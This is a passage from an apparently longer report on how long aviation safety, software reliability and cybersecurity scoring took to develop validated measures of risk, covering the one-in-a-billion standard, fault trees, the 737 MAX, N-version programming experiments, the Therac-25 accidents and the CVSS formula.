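On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The planes were flying outside controlled airspace, where crews had to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. The danger came from how the country managed air traffic, so a strength test could not have prevented the collision. In 1958 Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the agency that became the FAA.

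The Comets had carried no flight recorders, so investigators had to work out how they broke up from wreckage, victims' injuries and scale models. From 1958, US rules required recorders on large airliners that flew at high altitude. Early recorders scratched speed, height, heading and vertical acceleration onto metal foil. Cockpit voice recorders followed in the 1960s. With these recorders, investigators could learn what an aircraft had been doing before a crash, even when little of it survived.

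Engineers also changed how they dealt with fatigue. The Comet had a "safe-life" design, in which the maker estimates how many flights a part can endure and the airline repairs or replaces it before it reaches that number. Boeing designed the 707 to be "fail-safe", so that if one part broke, others would carry its load. This works only if someone finds the broken part before the others fail. In 1977 a 707 operated by Dan-Air lost half of its horizontal tail to metal fatigue while landing.

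In 1978 the FAA adopted a standard called damage tolerance, which assumes that cracks will occur. Engineers calculate how long a crack takes to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one, and they schedule several inspections within that time. For example, if the growth takes 12,000 flights, inspecting every 4,000 flights gives inspectors three chances to find the crack. If each inspection finds 90% of such cracks, only one in a thousand should escape all three.

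That last figure assumes each inspection has an independent chance of finding a crack, but the same inspectors may miss a crack in an awkward place every time. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage because of fatigue and failed bonding that nobody had detected.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Engineers can inspect cracks and calculate how they grow, but an airliner's controls, electronics and hydraulics can fail in many combinations, and regulators needed a way to decide which ones mattered. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current version of circular AC 25.1309, traces their method to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

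British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. A new aircraft should therefore suffer fewer than one such accident per ten million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

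(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Only the first of these numbers resembles a measurement. The fraction of one tenth was a rough estimate, and the figure of one hundred conditions was an assumption that made the work manageable. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different account, in which systems were causing four accidents per ten million hours and officials chose one per ten million as an improvement. Both accounts lead to the same limit of one in a billion. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be three times the intended maximum. In practice, many conditions are presumably far below the limit.

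The limit belongs to a scale on which worse outcomes must be rarer:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much less margin for safety, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

In 1970 the FAA put probability into its rule for large aircraft, which requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion does not appear in American law. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of the circular, offered guidance on how to show that a failure is extremely improbable. It explained that aircraft had become so complex that engineers could no longer always judge failures from tests and past data. The circular is advice, and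 a company may propose another method. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rule also forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely.

The number covers only part of the danger. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment, for example, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to work out a probability. The number also holds only if the factory builds the aircraft as designed. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the accident to a simple manufacturing or maintenance error.

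### How a fault tree reaches the number

Engineers reach such small numbers by combining larger ones in a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it. An "or" branch means any one of the failures below is enough, and an "and" branch means all of them must happen.

Suppose two hydraulic channels can each move a control surface, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If each channel fails with probability *p* = 3 in 100,000 per hour, and the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is

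*p*² = 0.00003 × 0.00003 = 0.0000000009, or 0.9 in a billion.

The design meets the limit, and a laboratory can check the figure for each channel. Under the zero-failure rule, the check requires 100,000 hours of testing without a failure, which twenty test rigs could complete in about seven months.

Everything now depends on independence. Suppose one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a fire or a faulty batch of seals. The tree needs another branch, and the probability becomes

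*p*² + 0.01*p* = 0.0000003009, or about 301 in a billion.

If only 1% of channel failures have a shared cause, the system is more than 300 times as dangerous as first calculated. For the system to stay within the limit, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one in 300,000 channel failures, and no test programme would produce enough failures to establish that.

Hidden failures have a similar effect. If the second channel is a standby that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken at any given time averages 1.5%, and the probability of losing both channels rises to about 450 in a billion. The FAA therefore gives special attention to failures that can go unnoticed and uses scheduled checks to limit how long they last.

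The FAA also asks engineers to search for shared causes of failure, for instance by examining everything installed in one part of the aircraft, but they cannot be sure of finding every cause. In June 1982 a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and all four engines stopped, although the crew later restarted them and landed safely. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that ambiguities in the idea of redundancy (having spare parts ready to take over) lead regulators to make imperfect predictions.

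### Why the calculations should not work

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators assess dangerous technologies, makes a broader case against the calculations. He points out in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that a tester would need more than 114,000 years to run one system for a billion hours. Even that would not be enough, because the zero-failure rule calls for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

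Redundancy calculations avoid the long wait but add assumptions. Downer notes that engineers must also decide whether each test resembles real flight closely enough. For example, when they test engines by firing birds into them, they use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but they still argue about which species to use, how many to fire and at what speed. An error that would hardly matter to a claim of one failure in a thousand can invalidate a claim of one in a billion. By this argument, nobody should be able to predict an airliner's reliability to that standard.

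Airliners are still about as reliable as calculated. Downer accepts this, and cites a 1998 estimate by Barnett and Wang that a passenger could take a random flight every day for 19,000 years before a fatal crash became more likely than not. That is about one chance of death in ten million per flight, or one in twenty million per hour if flights average two hours. The original target for systems alone was one serious accident in ten million hours. The FAA likewise says it has kept the Concorde-era values because the resulting safety has proved acceptable in service.

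Accident statistics are much better at supporting an estimate of the overall rate of systems accidents than an estimate of how often a particular failure occurs. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need ten years without a systems accident to show that the overall rate is below one in ten million hours, and a thousand years without a particular failure to show that it is rarer than one in a billion hours. The good record is therefore strong evidence that aircraft are safe, but it can't show whether fault trees made them so.

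Downer credits experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, and investigators learn from each accident. Regulators then assume that a new model will be about as reliable as the last one, much as an army predicts how often its rifles will jam. Airliner makers waited decades for military aircraft to try out electronic flight controls and composite materials before adopting them.

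Concorde is his test case because it departed so far from earlier airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. With only one crash, the 95% range for the underlying fatal crash rate is wide, from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million, but even the favourable end is about five times worse than the one in ten million for ordinary airliners. Concorde's clean record before the Paris crash had looked excellent, but it had made too few flights to support a claim that the rate was better than about one in 17,000.

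Downer's explanation seems right about where the confidence comes from, but it is hard to test. He counts composite airframes as a cautious step because the military had used them first, but other researchers found that many engineers regarded them as a radical innovation. If successful innovations can usually be counted as cautious, the theory risks explaining every outcome. The fault trees may also help in a way that accident rates can't reveal, by making engineers look for combinations of failures they would otherwise have missed.

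### The 737 MAX and the missing pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for Downer than Concorde because it was an updated version of an aircraft with fifty years of service. Boeing had given it larger engines and added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings triggered it repeatedly until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

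When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use a familiar procedure to switch off the motor moving the tail. It therefore rated the failure as "major" in normal flight instead of catastrophic. This made the permitted probability 10,000 times higher, so even an accurate fault tree would have been checked against the wrong limit. The rating also exempted mistaken MCAS activation from the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

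The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered MCAS alone, without the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that a broken sensor would also have caused. The pilots in the tests therefore faced a much simpler problem than the pilots in the crashes. Congressional investigators later found that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. The Comet's tests had also been unrepresentative, because its makers used a cabin that was tougher than the real ones.

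The software itself did what its designers had specified. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes certifying AI systems on aviation's model, can therefore report that no airliner crash has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) had argued a decade earlier that regulators of complex technologies can't fully judge the engineering themselves, so they delegate. That may explain the practice, but delegation also left Boeing, which wanted the approval, to supply the crucial assumption about pilots.

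Congress passed a reform act in 2020, and in response the FAA's 2024 circular puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots must respond to a failure. The circular still gives no probability that pilots will make an error. The FAA "does not currently consider quantitative assessments of flightcrew errors to be feasible".

### Dating the milestones

For aircraft, we date the development of one measurement, the estimated frequency of catastrophic system failures. In the table, we count the years from 1919, when lasting airline services began, and from 1952, when jets started carrying passengers.

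| Milestone | Date | Years after 1919 | Years after 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreed measure: the Concorde standard uses failure probabilities per flight hour | 1960s | 41 to 50 | 8 to 17 |
| Binding use by a regulator: the FAA's rule adopts probability terms | 1970 | 51 | 18 |
| Reproducible standard method: the FAA's first circular | 1982 | 63 | 30 |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes: airliners' record is consistent with the overall target | 1998 | 79 | 46 |

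The lag is about 79 years from the first lasting airlines, or 46 from the first jet. The 1998 date is approximate. Barnett and Wang published their estimate that year, but airliners had probably flown enough hours to support the overall target some years earlier. The 1982 date is generous, since two teams can still draw different fault trees for the same system. Anyone who thinks experience rather than calculation produced the good record should treat the last milestone as not yet reached, which makes aviation a censored case with a lag of at least 107 years by 2026.

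American government inspectors were certifying aircraft in 1926, seven years after 1919 and more than half a century before the FAA published a method for estimating failure rates.

Cabin fatigue testing also matured faster. Only four years passed between the Comet's first passengers and the British rule requiring a valid test. Cabins were failing after about a thousand flights, and a water tank could reproduce years of flying in a few weeks. Engineers had no comparable way to speed up a failure that should happen once in a billion hours.

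## Software reliability: models that work only for modest claims

Companies began to run everyday business on computers in the 1950s. The British caterer J. Lyons and Company first used its own machine, LEO, for bakery accounts in 1951, and the US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC that year. IBM began delivering its 650 at the end of 1954 and built nearly 2,000. By the late 1960s, large programs were often late, over budget and full of errors. In October 1968 NATO gathered about fifty specialists in Garmisch, Germany, for a conference on "software engineering", which was then more a goal than an established discipline. Unlike bridge engineers, who could calculate what load a beam would bear, programmers had no accepted way to work out how often a program would fail.

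### Failure without wear

Software has no parts that wear out or crack, as a pump does. Its faults are mistakes in the design or code that are there from the first day, and it fails only when an input reaches one of them. Because the inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures do too, and engineers can treat them as random. Reliability therefore has a meaning for software even though a program is, strictly speaking, either correct or incorrect, as two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, pointed out in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

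Suppose a program miscalculates the age of anyone born on 29 February. It will fail for about one in 1,461 customers of an insurer that serves the general public, but for every member of a club for people born on leap days. A program's failure rate therefore depends on how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that nobody could yet use test results from one setting to calculate how reliable a program would be in another.

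Engineers can convert a failure probability per input into an hourly rate by multiplying it by the number of inputs per hour. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second gets 36,000 an hour. To fail less than once in a billion hours, it must fail on fewer than about three in every hundred trillion inputs.

### Counting the faults that remain

In 1972 Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models of reliability growth, the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults. They assumed that a program starts with *N* faults, that each contributes the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that programmers fix one fault perfectly after each failure. The failure rate after *i* − 1 repairs is then

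λᵢ = φ(*N* − *i* + 1).

If a program starts with 20 faults, and each causes an average of 0.01 failures per hour of running, the model gives these figures:

| Repairs made | Failures per hour | Average wait for the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 hours |
| 19 | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| 20 | 0 | No more failures |

Testers don't know *N* or φ, so they record how long the program runs between failures and choose the values that make those times most likely. If the times are getting longer, testers can use the model to estimate how many faults remain.

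Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, found that the original model's estimates were too optimistic for almost every set of real failure records they analysed. On one system, from the 25th failure onwards, the model repeatedly estimated that no faults remained, even though the program continued to fail.

The likely cause is the assumption that all faults are equally serious. Suppose that 5 of the 20 faults each cause 0.03 failures per hour and the other 15 share the remaining 0.05. The serious ones tend to show up first, and fixing all five lowers the rate steadily from 0.20 to 0.05. A straight line through those points reaches zero after about two more repairs, but 15 faults remain. An experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, whose data Butler and Finelli reprint, shows how unequal real faults can be. In one program, the second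 repair cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 11%, and the sixth cut it from 0.12% to 0.08%. The reduction from the second repair was about 2,000 times as large as the reduction from the sixth.

Later models relaxed some of these assumptions. John Musa of Bell Labs argued for counting the time a program spends running instead of calendar days, since an idle program can't fail. He also collected the failure records that other researchers used to check their models. Littlewood, a mathematician at City University in London, worked with Verrall on a model that treated the effect of each repair as uncertain and could represent a program that was getting worse. Littlewood and Sofer's version of the original model still treated all faults as equal but changed how the model was fitted to the data. It predicted better than the original on every set of records they compared, but *A Bayesian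 modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model*, the journal version of their work, reports that its predictions still tended to be too optimistic.

By 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought accurate predictions were possible for many programs. No model was accurate for every program, and nobody could tell in advance which one would suit a given program. But an engineer could run several models on the program's failure record, check how well each had predicted the failures that followed, and trust the one that had done best. The test inputs also had to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini cited an industrial case from 1986 in which predictions from testing proved accurate in later operation.

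Progress slows as a program improves, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A better model can't fix this, because the failures it would need as data have not happened.

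### Three billion hours of testing

The limit for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, one per billion hours, is far outside that range. The zero-failure rule requires three billion hours (342,000 years) of testing, which would take 34 years even with ten thousand copies of the program running side by side.

Butler and Finelli checked whether a growth model could shorten the testing. They fitted a curve to the failure data for Nagel and Skrivan's program and generously assumed that it would hold even at very low failure rates. For the program to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. (The resemblance to the zero-failure figure is a coincidence.) For the experiment's other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

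Software that seldom has to act is an exception. If a program receives one input a day in service and testers can feed it ten a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. This might apply to an emergency shutdown system, but not to flight controls, which run constantly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from what the assessor believes before the test. For an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another *t* hours without one is

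*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run a billion hours without failure is one in a million. An assessor can get higher probabilities by starting with a more favourable belief about the software, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief rather than from the test.

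Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Ten thousand machines, each running a program at a thousand times its normal speed, would simulate 342,000 years of operation in about twelve days. Engineers would then have to worry more about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct. An error in either could easily hide a failure expected once in a billion hours.

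### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Aircraft engineers reach very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones, as in the example of two hydraulic channels. Software engineers hoped to do the same with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli work through a case with three programs, each wrong on one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, at least two are wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. If the programs don't fail independently, the system's chance of failing in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

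Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program they had already checked heavily.

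The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, nearly 1% of the total. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about one time in seven, so the acceptance test could not have reliably excluded it.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The gap between the expected and actual counts is about 100 standard errors, compared with 2.72 for the difference in deaths in the streptomycin trial.

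Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results when the computer rounded the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

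Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

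Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. They had originally claimed the result only for one small program, and they accepted that extra versions might still help, though by less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, later found clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

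AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which produced 69 programs in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, two or more failed on the same input for 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues still call N-version programming a useful strategy, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold gain. Based on their expected count, independent failures would have brought the average down to about 0.3, a more than thousandfold gain.

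Voting may therefore be worthwhile, but nobody can calculate its benefit from the versions' separate failure rates. Engineers could test the whole system instead, but even a very long test can badly mislead them. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for a century, see no shared failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times as reliable as it is.

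### Certifying the work instead of the result

Regulators still had to decide whether computers could fly aircraft. They used process assurance, which means approving software because its developers followed prescribed steps. In aviation, the steps come from DO-178, a standard written by committees of industry and government experts. The 1985 edition sets no limit on the probability of software errors because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". The FAA's billion-hour limit for aircraft systems also left out software faults.

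The 1992 edition, DO-178B, sorts software into five levels by the harm that a failure could cause. At the most critical level, developers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement, have independent people check much of the work, and show by testing that each condition in every decision can change the outcome on its own. For a warning that should sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, this takes three tests. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. Meeting these requirements shows that the developers worked carefully, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

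IEC 61508, a standard for industrial equipment that first appeared in the late 1990s, links software practices to failure rates through four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, equipment that runs continuously should fail dangerously less than once in a hundred million hours. The standard recommends stricter techniques for writing software at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at the top level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about what reliability they could claim after following it.

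The best evidence for process assurance is aviation's record. Levy and Perl observe that no airliner crash has been blamed on a failure of DO-178 software. That record covers decades of flying and would be very unlikely if the standard routinely let dangerous faults through. But airliner makers all follow the standard and also use backup systems, trained pilots and cautious designs, so without a control group, the record can't show how much of the safety comes from the prescribed steps. The 737 MAX also exposed a gap, because a process that checks software against its specification will approve a program that correctly implements a dangerous specification.

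A method's good record is weaker evidence about the next product than it might seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. They also found little hard evidence for individual practices, such as testing every condition separately, which is expensive. By 2011, they still saw nobody systematically recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

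In the same paper, they suggest that good practice is better interpreted as evidence that a program may have no faults at all. If an assessor has sound reasons to be 90% sure that a program has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 90%, however long it runs. This approach suits small, simple programs best. It also explains why process standards might work even though they can't supply a failure rate, but the assessor still has to justify the 90% figure.

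### Therac-25 and numbers without a basis

Some safety engineers oppose putting any probability on design faults, because they think it tempts people to fool themselves. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is a good example of what worries them. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it used a far stronger electron beam and put a metal target in the beam's path. Earlier models had hardware that blocked the beam if the settings did not match, but in the Therac-25 AECL left much of that protection to software.

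Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. In Texas, if an operator quickly corrected a mistyped treatment mode, the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in place.

AECL had produced a fault tree for the machine in 1983. It left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, but still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Nancy Leveson, of the 27-version experiment, and Clark Turner later investigated the accidents and found no justification for the figure. Under the zero-failure rule, supporting it would have taken 300 billion trials without a failure. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four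 more patients then received overdoses.

The case supports process assurance at least as strongly as it counts against using probabilities. One person had written the software with little documentation, which a standard like DO-178 would have forbidden. The fault tree was misleading because it had no data behind it, and applying the zero-failure rule would have shown this at once. Littlewood and Strigini defend probabilities because calculating them can show that nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system.

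### What engineers can claim in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made modest claims more rigorous. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Roughly the same number is needed to be 99% sure that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

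Few assessors hold such an exact belief. Salako and Muhammad therefore ask only for the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few broad ranges, and then calculate the worst result consistent with those answers. In one version of the example, the requirement rises to 46,861 failure-free demands. If the software fails once during testing, the total is 9,229 under the original belief and 52,320 under the cautious one. The tenfold gap at zero failures comes entirely from how much the assessor claims to know before testing starts. Even so, a test laboratory can run this many demands. Salako and Muhammad agree with the 1993 papers that demonstrating very high reliability is often infeasible.

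*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) reduces the amount of testing by analysing the code as well as running it. In its example, a logic-solving program proves that a safety monitor can fail only when its input is 50 or more. Inputs that large occur about once in 176 uses. To show that the monitor fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer would need about 170 tests on them without a failure, instead of 29,956 on inputs of all sizes. The paper's tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. It achieves this only on programs with fairly simple arithmetic, and someone must already know how often each input occurs in real use.

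General models for predicting failures have made less progress. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) searched the research literature for a way to calculate the chance of a failure in an hour of operation, and found nothing better than worst-case estimates. Littlewood and Strigini were less pessimistic in 1993, but they recommended trusting a model only after checking its predictions on the program in question, and never offered one that would work on every program.

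Regulators can also avoid needing extreme reliability from software. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, a level that about 30,000 tests without a failure can support. A plant that needs more protection must add a separate safety system. Designers have sometimes counted on much higher reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. The requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier had been one in ten million.

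### Dating the milestones

The measurement we are dating here is the rate at which software fails in use. We count the years from 1955, when computers like the IBM 650 were spreading through offices.

| Milestone | Modest claims, up to one failure in 10,000 demands | One failure in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| First agreed measure: failures per unit of running time | 1972 (17 years) | 1972 (17 years) |
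| Reproducible standard method: engineers compare several models on a program's own failure record | 1986 (31 years) | Not reached |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes: predictions from testing hold up in later operation | 1986 (31 years) | Not reached |
| Binding use by a regulator: British nuclear guidance limits what assessors may assume | 1991 (36 years) | Not reached |

For modest claims the lag is about 36 years, though the last three dates are generous. The 1986 dates rest on work with a limited number of programs, and the British guidance was a draft that capped claims without requiring anyone to measure a failure rate. A stricter reader could reasonably say that software has not reached these milestones even for modest claims.

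There is still no mature way to measure whether software is as reliable as aircraft need it to be, so this case is censored, with a lag of at least 71 years by 2026. Regulators have relied on DO-178 for decades, but it does not count as such a measurement because it checks how people built the software, not how often the software fails.

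## Cybersecurity scoring: a number adopted before it was validated

A program that fails on one random input in a million may be reliable enough for ordinary use. But an attacker who finds that input can make the program fail every time. Failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a system will resist an attack. Governments and companies have nonetheless graded security for more than forty years, and the most widely used grade became compulsory before anyone had shown that it predicts attacks.

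### From certified systems to lists of flaws

Until the 1960s, a locked door could protect a computer. Then time-sharing let several people use one machine at once, and defence and intelligence agencies needed to keep classified data from ordinary users. Many experts wanted to set security standards and test systems against them. In his cybersecurity case study for Microsoft's series on testing, Stewart Baker calls this approach "at best a partial success".

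The US Department of Defense published its computer security criteria in 1983 and made them a department standard in 1985. They were known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a mathematical check of the design. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a middling C2 in 1995, but the evaluators had assessed it without a network connection, so the grade did not apply to networked computers.

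In the 1990s, American, Canadian and European governments merged their separate schemes into the Common Criteria. Under this standard, the maker states which threats a product resists, and a laboratory checks the claim at one of seven levels. A higher level requires more evidence and closer scrutiny, but it doesn't necessarily mean the product is harder to attack. Windows 2000 was certified at level 4 in October 2002. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Like the aviation software standard DO-178, the Common Criteria largely provide process assurance, and certification doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

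A more modest approach was to catalogue known flaws. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list with 321 entries. Each flaw got one identifier, so people could tell when they were discussing the same one. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28,961 flaws were published in 2023 alone. No organisation could fix them all at once, so security teams wanted a way to rank them.

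A US government advisory council commissioned a system for ranking vulnerabilities in 2003. The first version of the result, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), came out in February 2005 without peer review, according to Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2, CVSSv3 and Their Shortcomings* (2025). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, took it over and released version 2 in 2007, 3 in 2015, 3.1 in 2019 and 4 in November 2023.

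### How a flaw scores 9.8

In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Suppose anyone on the internet can use a flaw to take complete control of a web server, without an account and without tricking a user into clicking anything. The specification from FIRST assigns these weights:

| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
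| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | All | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost (can the attacker alter data)? | All | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? | All | 0.56 |
| Does the damage cross a security boundary? | No | Selects the formula |

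The first four weights give a score for how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

The next three give a score for the damage:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873.

The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8 under the scoring rules. Scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". If a user had to click a link first, the last 0.85 would become 0.62 and the score would fall to 8.8, which is "high".

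The weights in the CVSS formula come from expert opinion. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how a FIRST committee labelled a set of real flaws by severity in 2014 and 2015, then hired mathematicians to find a formula that reproduced the labels. No formula could match them all, so the committee accepted errors of up to half a point. The specification doesn't explain why the formula has its form, including a term raised to the 15th power for attacks that cross a security boundary.

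Mell and colleagues then tested the formula. Twelve committee experts compared 66 combinations of answers that together covered 90% of published flaws. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore summarises its makers' beliefs well. But the test didn't compare scores with attacks, so the formula would have passed equally well if the experts had been wrong about which flaws are dangerous.

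The score also leaves out much of what a security team needs to know. It measures severity, and FIRST warns that users must separately consider how many customers a flaw affects, how much money they could lose and whether lives are at risk. A flaw that scores 9.8 on an isolated test machine may matter far less than one that scores 6 on a hospital's drug pumps. SecurityWeek reports that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems have long complained of misleading scores.

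In 2018 Spring and colleagues criticised companies for treating the basic score as a measure of risk. They also objected that its formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified" (recounted in Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). The 2022 test of the formula, which Spring co-wrote, partly answered the second objection by showing that the formula fits expert opinion, but the first objection still stands.

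### Different analysts, different scores

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of flaw. One was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and it runs in visitors' browsers. The official guidance counts opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants said the attack required any. Participants also split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage crosses a security boundary, for each of the five flaws tested. With that split, two randomly chosen analysts would agree about 52% of the time.

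These disagreements change the result. For a cross-site scripting flaw that does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity, the two disputed questions produce four possible scores:

| | Damage stays inside the boundary | Damage crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor must do something | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| The visitor need not do anything | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Three of these scores are "medium" and one is "high".

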